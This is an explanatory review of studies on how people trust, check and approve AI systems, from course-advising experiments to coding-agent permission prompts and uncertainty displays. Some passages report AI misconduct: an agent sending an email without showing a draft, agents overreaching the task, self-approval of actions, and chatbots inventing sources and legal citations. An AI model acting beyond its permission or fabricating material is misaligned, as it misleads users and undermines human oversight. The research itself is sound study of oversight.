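In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students planning their courses with a human advisor. In half of the sessions, the student chose a course that broke the rules and the advisor did not notice at first. Depending on the group, the advisor then found the problem in a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check the schedule, or received an automatic warning from the assistant. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

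Participants rated how likely they were to use the same advisor again, from 1 to 7.

| Who checked the schedule | No mistake | Mistake | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor alone | 6.36 | 4.39 | −1.97 |
| AI, when the advisor asked | 6.10 | 4.89 | −1.21 |
| AI, automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | −0.61 |

The advisor's mistake made people less willing to return to the advisor (F = 26.29, p < .001, η² = .15) and reduced their trust on every measure. When no AI was involved, the advisor's trustworthiness rating fell from about 85 to 64 out of 100.

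Trust in the AI assistant did not differ significantly between sessions where it caught a mistake and sessions without one. When there was a mistake, trust in the advisor and AI as a team fell on two of the three questions about it, but less consistently than trust in the advisor. Introducing the AI did not significantly change trust in the advisor, whether or not there had been a mistake.

In the table, the mistake seems to do less harm when the AI checks the schedule, especially if it does so automatically. But this pattern was not statistically significant. With only 22 to 29 people in each group, the experiment was likely to detect a medium-sized effect but not a small one. So an AI safety check may protect an advisor's reputation a little, but we can't tell from this experiment.

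Participants reasonably gave the AI little credit, since they saw it make only one correction and couldn't check whether that correction was right. They might respond differently to an assistant that had caught many errors or showed them the rule it applied. The AI was also never wrong, so the experiment can't show whom people would blame if the AI rejected a valid course and the advisor agreed.

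Kim, Daneshi and colleagues conclude that people continued to hold the human advisor responsible. They infer this from the trust ratings, because they did not ask participants who was responsible. If they are right, an advisor has a reason to check a schedule with AI before speaking to the student, so that the student never sees a mistake. The student would get the same schedule but would not learn how much the AI contributed to it.

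### Questions about facts and questions about people

The social setting can include what a question is about, as well as who is watching. To see whether the topic affects whom people ask, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *A race to belief*, gave 102 psychology and nursing students in Colombia 30 imaginary situations in which they needed either facts or guidance about relationships. For each one, students moved a slider between an AI system such as ChatGPT and a human source to show which they preferred. They tended to favour AI for the factual questions and people for the interpersonal ones.

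The researchers modelled each decision as a gradual build-up of evidence, represented by a marker that starts between two lines, one for asking AI and one for asking a person. As a student thinks, each consideration moves the marker towards one of the lines, and the student decides when it reaches either one. The drift rate is the marker's average speed and direction. It can't be observed directly, so the researchers estimated it from what students chose and how long they took. If students chose the same source quickly and consistently, the estimated drift towards that source was fast.

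In this study, negative numbers mean a drift towards AI and positive numbers mean a drift towards people. The average drift was −1.26 for factual questions and 0.70 for interpersonal ones. The marker started at 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is the midpoint, so students had almost no general preference before considering the question. The finish lines were slightly further apart for interpersonal questions, which suggests students were a little more cautious with them. According to the model, students' preferences came mainly from how they weighed each situation, not from a general liking for AI or people.

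The AI option was always on the left, but this can't explain why students preferred different sources for different questions. Reading time is a bigger concern because the model did not estimate it separately for each situation, so time spent reading a long description could be mistaken for slow evidence accumulation. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas report that drift rates matched students' slider positions closely, with an average correlation of .74. But they used one drift rate per situation for all the students and estimated it partly from the same slider responses, so the correlation mostly shows that students agreed about which situations suited AI.

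The researchers suggest that the fast drift towards AI reflects a lack of critical scrutiny, which could explain why trust in AI collapses after errors. They did not test this, because nobody in the experiment received an answer. Students may have decided quickly because they had often asked a chatbot similar questions. The students also didn't say whether they would check the answer, so someone who preferred AI for a fact might still have checked it elsewhere.

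The students' preference for people on personal matters resembles the low trust in AI for relationships that Guidi and colleagues found in Italy. But choosing a human source on a slider has no consequences, so students who favoured a friend's advice might still take a private problem to a chatbot to avoid being judged, as some people in the interviews and diaries did.

### Rude errors and failures to respond

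An AI system can also do what someone asked and still offend them. In *Off the Mark*, Mueller, Kuester and von Janda (2022) call this a social error. They compared it with technical errors, in which the system fails to carry out the task, in four studies where people imagined using a voice assistant.

In the first two studies, with 268 and 339 participants, someone asked the assistant to tell a joke to family and friends. In the minor technical error, the assistant asked for the request three times and then said that it couldn't help. In the severe one, it did not respond. The minor social error was an offensive joke about blondes, and the severe one was a racist joke. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they would want to use the assistant again.

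| Error | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Minor technical | 3.44 | 3.35 |
| Severe technical | 3.41 | 3.52 |
| Minor social | 5.37 | 4.62 |
| Severe social | 3.46 | 2.35 |

People were much more forgiving of the joke about blondes than of either technical failure. They considered an assistant that told it about as competent and likeable as one that told a harmless joke. But they did not forgive the racist joke, and in the second study it put them off more than no joke at all. Freel and colleagues found similar leniency towards minor errors with their image classifier.

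Mueller and colleagues attribute the difference to people expecting machines to be competent but not to understand feelings, which makes a technical failure more disappointing than a tactless joke. A simpler explanation is that the assistant with the technical failure told no joke at all, while the other told one about blondes. The voice assistant users surveyed by Baughan and colleagues also lost more confidence after an assistant failed to respond than after some other kinds of error. A fairer comparison would use a technical error that still produced something, such as a joke with the wrong punchline.

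The minor and severe technical errors also had similar consequences, since the family doesn't hear a joke whether the assistant apologises or stays silent. So their similar ratings don't show that people ignore severity when a system breaks down. People might react much more strongly to a medical device that stopped responding.

The third study, with 301 people, compared an assistant that ignored a request for music with one that played a sexually explicit song. Both errors lowered trust in the assistant's competence, but the explicit song lowered it less. People also said they would be more willing to reuse the assistant that played the song (an average rating of 4.26, compared with 3.80). The reported p-value of .041 for this difference is one-sided, and the usual two-sided test gives about .08, so this result is weaker than those for the jokes.

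Social errors can also hurt people other than the user. A user who is not blonde may find a joke about blondes harmless even when it insults a blonde guest. Mueller and colleagues warn that tolerating such errors could reinforce the stigma that minorities face. A company that tracks only whether customers keep using its assistant might never learn that the assistant is insulting their guests.

In the fourth study, with 337 people, the assistant's task was to suggest gifts for a friend. For some participants, it also explained that it had used their search history and other customers' ratings. When the assistant made a social error by suggesting offensive gifts, including a T-shirt that made light of hitting women, the explanation improved people's opinion of it. But when the assistant failed to suggest any gifts, the explanation made people think it less useful and want to use it less. Mueller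 and colleagues suggest that the explanation had raised people's hopes.

### What an apology changes

Chatbots often apologise when users point out a mistake. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people to compare three kinds of apology. A rote apology said only "I'm sorry". An explanatory apology also gave the cause of the mistake, and an empathic one acknowledged the harm or inconvenience to the user.

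Participants read three conversations between a chatbot and a user called Alice. In one, the chatbot got the time of her reservation wrong. In another, it suggested nursing or teaching after she said she liked solving problems and working in teams. She asked whether it would have said the same to a boy. In the third, she wanted a source for her research and the chatbot invented one. For each conversation, participants compared the apologies in pairs and picked the better one each time.

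| Mistake | Preferred apology |
|---|---|
| Wrong reservation time | Explanatory, then empathic, then rote |
| Biased career advice | Empathic, with no clear difference between the other two |
| Invented source | No clear preference |

People who chose the explanatory apology often said they liked knowing why the mistake had happened. For the reservation, the chatbot explained that it had not accounted for the time zone. For the career advice, it attributed the mistake to stereotypes in its training data, which some participants thought was an excuse. The empathic apology annoyed some participants, who found it insincere or patronising. Some did not think the career advice needed an apology.

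People said they were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the wrong reservation time than after the biased advice or the invented source (F = 6.38, p = .0018). A possible reason is that a time zone error is easy to understand and affects few answers, whereas a chatbot that invents one source may invent others. But participants gave one rating for each mistake, not for each apology, so the ratings can't show whether a better apology would have restored their trust.

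The experiment measured which apology people preferred, not whether an apology changed how much they relied on the chatbot. Nobody had to decide whether to use another of its answers, and the experiment did not test a chatbot that corrected its mistake without apologising. Every apology came with a correction that satisfied Alice. Real users may get a second wrong answer, and an explanation might then be as unwelcome as it was from the assistant that failed to find any gifts.

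An explanation could still help people decide what to check. After hearing about the time zone, Alice might check the chatbot's times when she travels but not when she is at home. Sympathy alone wouldn't help her predict when the chatbot will next be wrong. But a chatbot can also invent a plausible explanation, which would lead her to check the wrong things. Researchers could test this by giving people a mix of right and wrong answers after each kind of apology and recording which ones they checked. A good apology would lead them to check more of the wrong answers without checking more of the right ones.

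## What people do in actual use

In surveys and experiments, people often say they would be more careful with AI when a mistake could do serious harm, but in actual use their behaviour depends less on the stakes. Chatbot users let many errors pass without comment, and software developers often approve an AI agent's actions without reading them properly, even when other people's safety depends on the software. But people object when an agent does something they can't undo.

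### Errors that draw no complaint

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) covers a study of 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of chats by people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers release their anonymised transcripts.

Three AI models first tagged each conversation for 63 signals, such as a factual error by the chatbot or frustration from the user. One of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, then read a summary of the tags, without the conversation, and decided whether the chatbot had failed. A failure counted as visible if the user reacted, for example by complaining, correcting the chatbot or repeating the request, and as invisible if the user gave no sign of a problem.

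By this method, the chatbot failed in 63 per cent of conversations. Of those failures, 79 per cent were invisible, 12 per cent were visible and the rest were mixed.

In the most common pattern, the "walkaway", the user left before getting what they seemed to need. In the "silent mismatch", the chatbot gave a plausible answer to a question the user had not asked. In the "confidence trap", it stated something false with complete certainty and the user accepted it. A rarer pattern was the "death spiral", in which the chatbot kept giving much the same answer however often the user corrected it.

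Among the ten most common subjects, software development was most strongly associated with visible failures, since programmers can run the code and see whether it works. Silent mismatches were most strongly associated with creative writing, where it is harder to say that an answer is wrong.

A user's silence after an AI error can mean several things. Suppose someone asks for ten vegetarian recipes and one of them contains fish sauce. She might notice and not care, because nine recipes are enough. She might lose interest and close the window without reading the list. Or she might miss the fish sauce and serve the dish to a vegetarian friend. The transcript would be the same in all three cases, but she knowingly accepted the error only in the first.

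An AI may have been useful even when the user stops it partway through a task. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined why people interrupted Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In 7 per cent of interruptions, the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

The share of failures that were invisible drops to 50 per cent in conversations where the user wrote more than one message. Both figures are rough measures of how often people let errors pass. Objecting requires a second message, so the lower figure leaves out many users who stayed silent. The higher figure includes people who asked one question and left satisfied with an imperfect answer.

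The failure rate is also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94 per cent of their failure labels when both read the same summaries, but on only 86 per cent when they read the conversations. Their agreement on the summaries doesn't show that the summaries were accurate. The two models agreed only moderately on whether an answer contained a factual error (κ = 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Nobody asked the users what they had wanted, so identifying the silent mismatches was partly guesswork.

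Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7 per cent to under 10 per cent. They report that most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but no user saw the new answers, so we can't tell whether anyone would have noticed the mistakes. People may speak up more often when an error matters to them, but Potts and Sudhof didn't rate the stakes of each conversation, so we can't check this with their figures.

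### What people complain about unprompted

Some users take their complaints to app stores, where they often write about something other than wrong answers. Hossain, Jahan and Shammo (2026), in *What Users Think of Generative AI*, used software to sort 17,012 reviews of six chatbot apps by topic and tone. The reviews date from September 2025 to May 2026. These four topics drew mostly negative reviews:

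| Topic | Reviews | Share that were negative |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | 65 | 91% |
| Signing in and accounts | 566 | 89% |
| Server errors | 163 | 83% |
| Subscription prices | 388 | 73% |

None of the 20 largest topics was specifically about wrong answers, but reviewers may still have mentioned them often. The software left 27 per cent of reviews unsorted, and it did poorly on abstract themes such as trust when Hossain and colleagues compared its results with human coding. Users also have to recognise a wrong answer before they can complain about it, whereas a failed sign-in is obvious.

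On Reddit, performance gets more attention. For *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025) had people label a sample of posts, then used AI models to classify 230,576 posts from November 2022 to June 2025. Posts expressing trust slightly outnumbered those expressing distrust, and the balance shifted around major model releases. Personal experience was the most common reason for either attitude. One user complained that GPT-4 had suddenly begun to misinterpret simple prompts that had always worked.

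The 13 kinds of trust and distrust in the study include reliability, competence and deception, but none covers what the person could lose. So a post about a bad joke and one about bad medical advice could both count as complaints about unreliability.

Neither source represents users in general. People with strong opinions are more likely to review an app, and about half of the reviews gave five stars while a quarter gave one. The Reddit posts came from 39 forums chosen because they discuss AI and related technology. Someone who uses a chatbot twice a month to write emails is unlikely to visit them. People who never noticed an error, or who noticed and didn't mind, have little reason to post, but we would most need to hear from them to learn which errors users accept.

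### Doubting without checking

Watching people work can reveal doubts that would not appear in a log. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) observed 20 people with no training in data analysis or chart design as they made charts with ChatGPT. Each completed three tasks, such as showing an imaginary film investor which genres performed best.

Of the 178 charts ChatGPT produced, 22 were unusable and another 20 were of little use. Eight participants expressed doubts about its output, and one said ChatGPT could "always get small things wrong, or pretty big things wrong". But only two of these eight, and one other participant, tried to check the data or the calculations. On average, participants rated their confidence in the results at 3.73 out of 5 and their intention to verify them at 2.93.

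Two participants made nearly identical line charts of film budgets and takings over the years, but the trends went in opposite directions because ChatGPT had plotted the average per film in one chart and the total for all films in the other. Neither user would have seen anything wrong from their own chart. One of them had said they didn't trust ChatGPT with complicated graphs, but a line chart looks simple.

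Participants wrote down 11 false conclusions, none of them copied from ChatGPT. Ten came from their own reading of flawed charts, so distrusting what ChatGPT said about the charts would not have been enough to prevent them. When participants noticed a problem, they often couldn't fix it. For example, 11 of their 16 attempts to tidy a cluttered chart failed.

These people had little reason to check, since no real investor would lose money and they received a $20 gift card for taking part. They also lacked the knowledge to check easily. By the expected-cost rule, it can be sensible to skip a difficult check when an error would do no harm. The study therefore shows that scepticism alone doesn't lead people to check, but we can't conclude that they would check as little if their own savings were at stake.

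### The email that went out unseen

An agent can act on its own mistake before the user can check it. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, send emails and run commands on a computer. They did five tasks that differed in privacy, stakes and reversibility. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

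| Task | Stakes, as the researchers rated them | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the right version of an assignment and check that nothing is missing | High | 3.80 | 2.40 |

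OpenClaw sent the email without showing the student a draft, and all 20 students mentioned this when asked what had been most confusing or risky about the task. Most still thought the message itself was adequate. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still expected a chance to read it first. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent acted without permission rather than that it made a mistake.

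Regret did not follow the researchers' ratings of the stakes. The assignment had the highest stakes, yet students cared least about the agent asking permission for that task, probably because OpenClaw only told them which file to submit. They could check the file before handing it in, and several said they would. Any mistake in the email reached the professor before the student could look for it. Students may have been responding to the harm an error could do before they could stop it, which is close to what the expected-cost rule recommends.

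Pochampally and colleagues argue that the email drew this reaction because it was both irreversible and visible to someone else, but they acknowledge that their design can't separate the two. The email was also rated least successful, at 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the other tasks, so some of the lost trust may reflect a worse result. Every student also did the tasks in the same order.

Some of the discomfort seems to come from not being told what an agent is doing, even when the action is harmless. In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised to find that OpenClaw had saved a file they hadn't asked for. They could have deleted it in a second, so irreversibility can't be the whole explanation.

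The researchers assigned the tasks, so we don't know which ones students would have chosen to delegate. Afterwards, nine students said they would use the agent only for low-risk personal tasks, and seven said they would use it for many everyday tasks. The emails went to a test account and the documents were fictional. Students trying to impress a real professor might have objected more strongly or read the instructions more carefully before telling the agent to send anything.

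### Approving an agent's actions

Thirteen of the 20 students wanted stronger confirmation prompts. Programmers who use coding agents already get many such prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests for permission to act but reject 39 per cent of the work plans it shows them.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that it takes 20 seconds to read a command properly and that a dangerous one would destroy ten hours of work. If one routine command in 10,000 is dangerous, reading each one saves an average of 3.6 seconds of work, which is less than the time it takes to read. If one file-deleting command in 100 is dangerous, reading each of those saves an average of six minutes. A sensible developer would approve the routine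 commands quickly and read the deletions properly.

Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands when asked for permission. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

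People also require approval less often as they gain experience. In its earlier analysis of usage logs, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the agent's work between a user's request and the agent's next stop.

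Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. This is plausible, but most interruptions aren't meant to prevent harm. People most often interrupted to supply technical information or corrections (32 per cent), and another 17 per cent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption may also come too late to save a deleted file. And people who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

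The logs contain less information about risk. In other companies' products built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on highly complex ones. But complex tasks aren't necessarily dangerous, and by a model's estimate, only 0.8 per cent of all the actions were irreversible.

Developers' own reports show a weak connection between the risk of an action and how closely they review it. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 64 per cent said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share who often did so was 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files and 36 per cent for connecting to the internet or outside tools, so developers took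 some account of what an action could do.

The developers with most reason to be careful were often less careful than others. Those whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm if they failed reported approving agents' requests without close review more than other developers did, for six of the seven kinds of action. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who carefully reviewed the code an agent wrote were only slightly less likely to approve its requests this way, with 61 per cent often approving something without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the rest.

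Some of these developers may have had other protection, such as working on a copy of the system where a bad command could do no damage. But Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more freedom were no more likely to use safeguards. Overall differences between developers explained 27.6 per cent of the variation in how much freedom they gave agents, while average differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained 2.1 per cent. The remaining variation could include developers adjusting to the activity in different ways, so these figures don't show that they ignored the task.

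Surveys such as this one have the same weaknesses as other self-reports of checking, but an experiment suggests the same. Participants in one group of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) set rules for when an agent had to ask their permission. When those rules led the agent to ask about actions that went beyond the task, participants approved 133 of 199.

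People's approvals may be poor evidence of what they want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software workers handle permissions, suggests that users must either tire themselves out with prompts or give up control. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent approve its own actions. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything, so reading the prompt carefully hardly helps.

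### Invented cases in court

A lawyer can look up a case in a minute or two to check that it exists, and answers to a judge, a client and a professional regulator if it turns out to be fake. Suppose one AI-supplied citation in 100 is invented, filing an invented one would cost the lawyer $10,000 in penalties and lost business, and looking up each citation takes $5 of the lawyer's time. Each check prevents an average loss of $100, so checking would be worthwhile even if the tool invented only one citation in 1,000.

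Yet people keep citing invented cases in court. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list of court decisions about filings that contained material made up by AI, usually fake citations. By 10 October 2026, it had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a software vendor that reviewed the list. Some of the people responsible were litigants representing themselves, who may not know how to look up a case or that a chatbot can invent one.

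Publicity hasn't stopped it. When the first widely reported case appeared in 2023, the programmer Simon Willison hoped it would warn other professionals. Two years later, when he wrote about Charlotin's list, he called this naive (Willison, 2025).

The list doesn't show why people didn't check. A lawyer who has used a chatbot for 50 filings without noticing an error may think it never invents cases. Another may know that it does but have only an hour before a deadline. In a law firm, the person who drafts a filing and the person who signs it may each assume that the other has checked it, as the pairs in Skitka's flight simulator may have done. Lawyers may also be so used to being accountable that it no longer makes them more careful, which could also explain the airline pilots' results.

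These cases show that some people don't check AI output even when the stakes are high and checking is easy. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. The 2,184 cases would be about 11 per cent of 20,000 filings, but only about 0.01 per cent of 20 million, in which case nearly everyone might be checking.

The number of cases is uncertain too. Charlotin doesn't try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court. The list leaves out fake citations that nobody notices and those that lawyers withdraw before the court rules on them. It also includes some decisions in which someone alleged the use of AI but nobody confirmed it. A growing list could mean that lawyers have become more careless, that more of them use AI, or that judges have become better at spotting invented cases.

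To get a rate, researchers could take a random sample of filings and look up every citation. They would also need to know which filings lawyers had prepared with AI, and lawyers who hadn't checked its work would have the most reason not to disclose that they used it.

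## Tests of designs that match trust to risk

A good design would lead people to check an AI tool's output more when they could lose a lot from an error, and less when they couldn't. Making the tool seem more or less trustworthy in general does not achieve this. If the woman with the photo app came to doubt all its answers, she would waste time asking her sister about tins. She might stop phoning the pharmacist about medicines if a more reassuring voice made her trust the app more.

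Trust ratings can't show whether a design works. Better measures are how often people follow wrong advice, how often they reject right advice, and how much effort they put into checking. Researchers have measured these things for several designs, but the experiments described here did not vary the consequences of an error, so they can show whether a design helps people find errors but not whether it helps them find the serious ones.

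### Putting uncertainty into words

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which 404 people in the United States answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups saw answers from an AI search engine, four of them right and four wrong. For two of these groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but"). Everyone could also look things up.

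| Share of questions people got right | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with impersonal hedges | AI with first-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| When the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 88.7% | 90.2% |
| When the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 40.1% | 47.8% |

First-person hedges improved people's accuracy by about nine percentage points. The smaller gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. But even with first-person hedges, people followed the AI on more than half of the questions it got wrong. People without the AI did best overall, since nearly all of them searched the internet and the AI's answers were no more accurate than guessing.

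The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. In the group with impersonal hedges, a hedge on a wrong answer raised people's accuracy from 32.8 to 48.0 per cent, but a hedge on a right answer lowered it from 94.8 to 83.1 per cent. This is a small net gain when the AI is wrong half the time. If the AI were right nine times in ten and people reacted in the same way, random hedges would reduce their accuracy by about nine percentage points. So hedges are more useful if they appear mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong, or that could do serious harm if they are.

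First-person hedges also seem to have made people warier of answers without a hedge. When the AI gave a wrong answer without one, people in the first-person group were right 43.6 per cent of the time, compared with 33.0 per cent for people who never saw hedges. This looks more like a general loss of trust than a better sense of which answers to check. The first-person group also rated their intention to use the system lower, at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges. A company might therefore hesitate to add hedges even if they help its users.

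Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, replaced the random hedges with a model's estimates of its uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers, half of which were again wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer. Another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw uncertain words shaded in red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

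None of the displays improved accuracy. People who saw one were right between 61.7 and 64.8 per cent of the time, compared with 65.7 per cent for people who saw none. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often, in 73 per cent of cases rather than 67. They may have assumed that unshaded words were safe, although the researchers did not test this.

People who saw the diagram checked the AI's answers less. They opened its links for 32 per cent of questions, compared with 56 per cent in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web for 25 per cent, compared with 34 per cent. Their accuracy was about the same, so many of the checks they skipped may have been of little use. One participant who described verifying answers carefully and feeling very confident got half the questions wrong.

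The estimates may explain the disappointing results, because language models are often overconfident even when they are wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues did not select for good estimates, so that the displays would resemble those of real systems. Expressing uncertainty can also backfire. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a study by Xu and colleagues in which a medium level of expressed uncertainty increased trust.

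### Comparing descriptions of a picture

Designers can also expose uncertainty by asking several models the same question and showing where they disagree. Chen and colleagues tried this with 15 blind and low-vision people, who already used AI to describe images. Each participant examined nine difficult pictures, including a blurred medicine bottle and a chart, and had up to four minutes to point out anything unreliable in the descriptions.

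For some pictures, participants received one description. For others, they received a list of nine, three from each of three models. For the rest, they received a summary of where the nine descriptions agreed and disagreed, along with a merged description that included the variations, such as "a small side table or a nightstand".

| | One description | List of nine | Summary and merged description |
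|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable claims reported per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Claims correctly reported as wrong or speculative | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| False alarms | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants reported 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with the summary and merged description as with a single description. False alarms also rose, but their share of the reports about wrong or speculative claims fell from 5 of 23 to 13 of 104, so participants were not just becoming suspicious of everything.

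The comparison may still overstate how well the design works in daily life. Nine descriptions contain more claims than one, so they probably contain more errors to find. The researchers also asked participants to look for errors, which people don't usually do when they want to know what is in a bottle. People can also find an unreliable claim without being able to make a better decision. If three models give different doses, the woman knows to phone the pharmacist but still doesn't know the correct dose.

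Disagreement between models was also an imperfect sign of error. One participant doubted a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models' outputs included it. Trusting a wrong answer because the models agree is more dangerous. If three models all misread a label in the same way, someone might skip a check she would otherwise have made.

The main drawback for users was the extra reading. A sighted person can glance across nine descriptions, but someone using a screen reader has to listen to them in order and remember each one. Thirteen of the 15 participants thought the list contained too much information, and some also found the merged description overwhelming. Eleven participants ranked the summary first.

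Participants seemed to want the comparison mainly for important questions. When they could try the system on their own pictures, the researchers classed 14 of the 18 they chose as high-stakes, a category that included health information and the path of a tornado but also online shopping. This suggests that people could use a comparison button selectively. The woman wouldn't have to tell the app about her husband's peach allergy, because she could press the button whenever she was cooking for him.

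### Earnings estimates for drivers

Most tests of uncertainty displays last less than an hour and put nothing important at risk. *Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024) instead studied 51 drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash as they decided when to work. A tool recommended hours and estimated earnings from past data. Drivers were to use it on seven days within two weeks but could ignore its advice.

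Each driver saw one of four versions of the estimates. The first showed average earnings for the week, and the second showed an average for each day. The third showed a range for the week, with pessimistic and optimistic figures around the average. The fourth showed the same range but replaced "you will earn" with more cautious wording about what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average. All four included hourly estimates.

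The table shows trust on a scale from 1 to 5 and an index of reliance from 0 to 1. The researchers counted drivers as relying on the tool if they planned to use it at least as much the next day and then completed that day's survey. The figures for the days of use are estimates from a statistical model.

| Version | Trust before use | Trust during use | Reliance during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly average | 3.34 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
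| Daily averages | 3.63 | 3.08 | 0.60 |
| Range | 4.18 | 3.52 | 0.50 |
| Range with cautious wording | 3.37 | 2.77 | 0.59 |

Ranges increased trust at first, although the researchers had expected them to reduce it by drawing attention to possible errors. By the end, trust did not differ significantly between the versions, but drivers who saw daily averages or cautiously worded ranges relied on the tool more than those who saw only a weekly average. A company that compared the versions only by trust ratings would have missed this difference.

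Chen, Sadeh and colleagues did not test whether the tool helped drivers earn more or choose better hours, so more reliance was not necessarily better. Part of the difference in reliance also came from drivers dropping out, and only 33 of the 51 completed all seven days.

A range can still help people take the stakes into account. Suppose a day's driving brings in $160 on average but may bring in as little as $90. A driver choosing between two free days can use the average. If she has a $150 bill due that evening, she should consider the lower figure and perhaps work an extra day beforehand. But people may not use a range this way. Of the four interviewed drivers who had seen ranges, three said they focused on the optimistic figure to some extent, and one lost trust in the tool mainly because the pessimistic figure seemed too low.

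### Making people think first

People can also over-rely on an AI's answer because they accept it before thinking about the question. Cognitive forcing functions are design features that interrupt this habit. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three of them on 199 people, who had to make meals healthier by replacing the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but it chose the wrong ingredient to replace a quarter of the time.

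One forcing design hid the AI's suggestion until people clicked to see it. Another made them choose for themselves first, and a third made them wait 30 seconds. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence score. The rest had no AI.

| Share who chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
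| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64 per cent of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 48 per cent of the time with a forcing design. But forcing did not improve their overall results. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people did slightly worse with forcing, choosing the correct ingredient about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent when they saw the suggestion immediately.

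For every 100 suggestions, forcing led people to follow about four fewer wrong ones but miss about four more right answers. That is worthwhile if following wrong advice does much more harm than missing a right answer, but not if both do equal harm. A designer could therefore use forcing for medicine labels and leave it out for tins. Buçinca and colleagues did not test this, since every question in their experiment was about a meal.

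People found the forcing designs more complex. When they trusted and liked the system more, they tended to do worse on questions the AI got wrong, so a company that chose a design by customer satisfaction might choose one that leads to over-reliance. Forcing was more helpful to people who enjoy demanding mental work than to people who don't.

Later tests of other ways to make people think had mixed results. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Giving people only part of an explanation, so that they had to work out the rest, reduced over-reliance compared with giving them none. But a full explanation worked better, so seeing the rest seems to have helped people more than working it out themselves.

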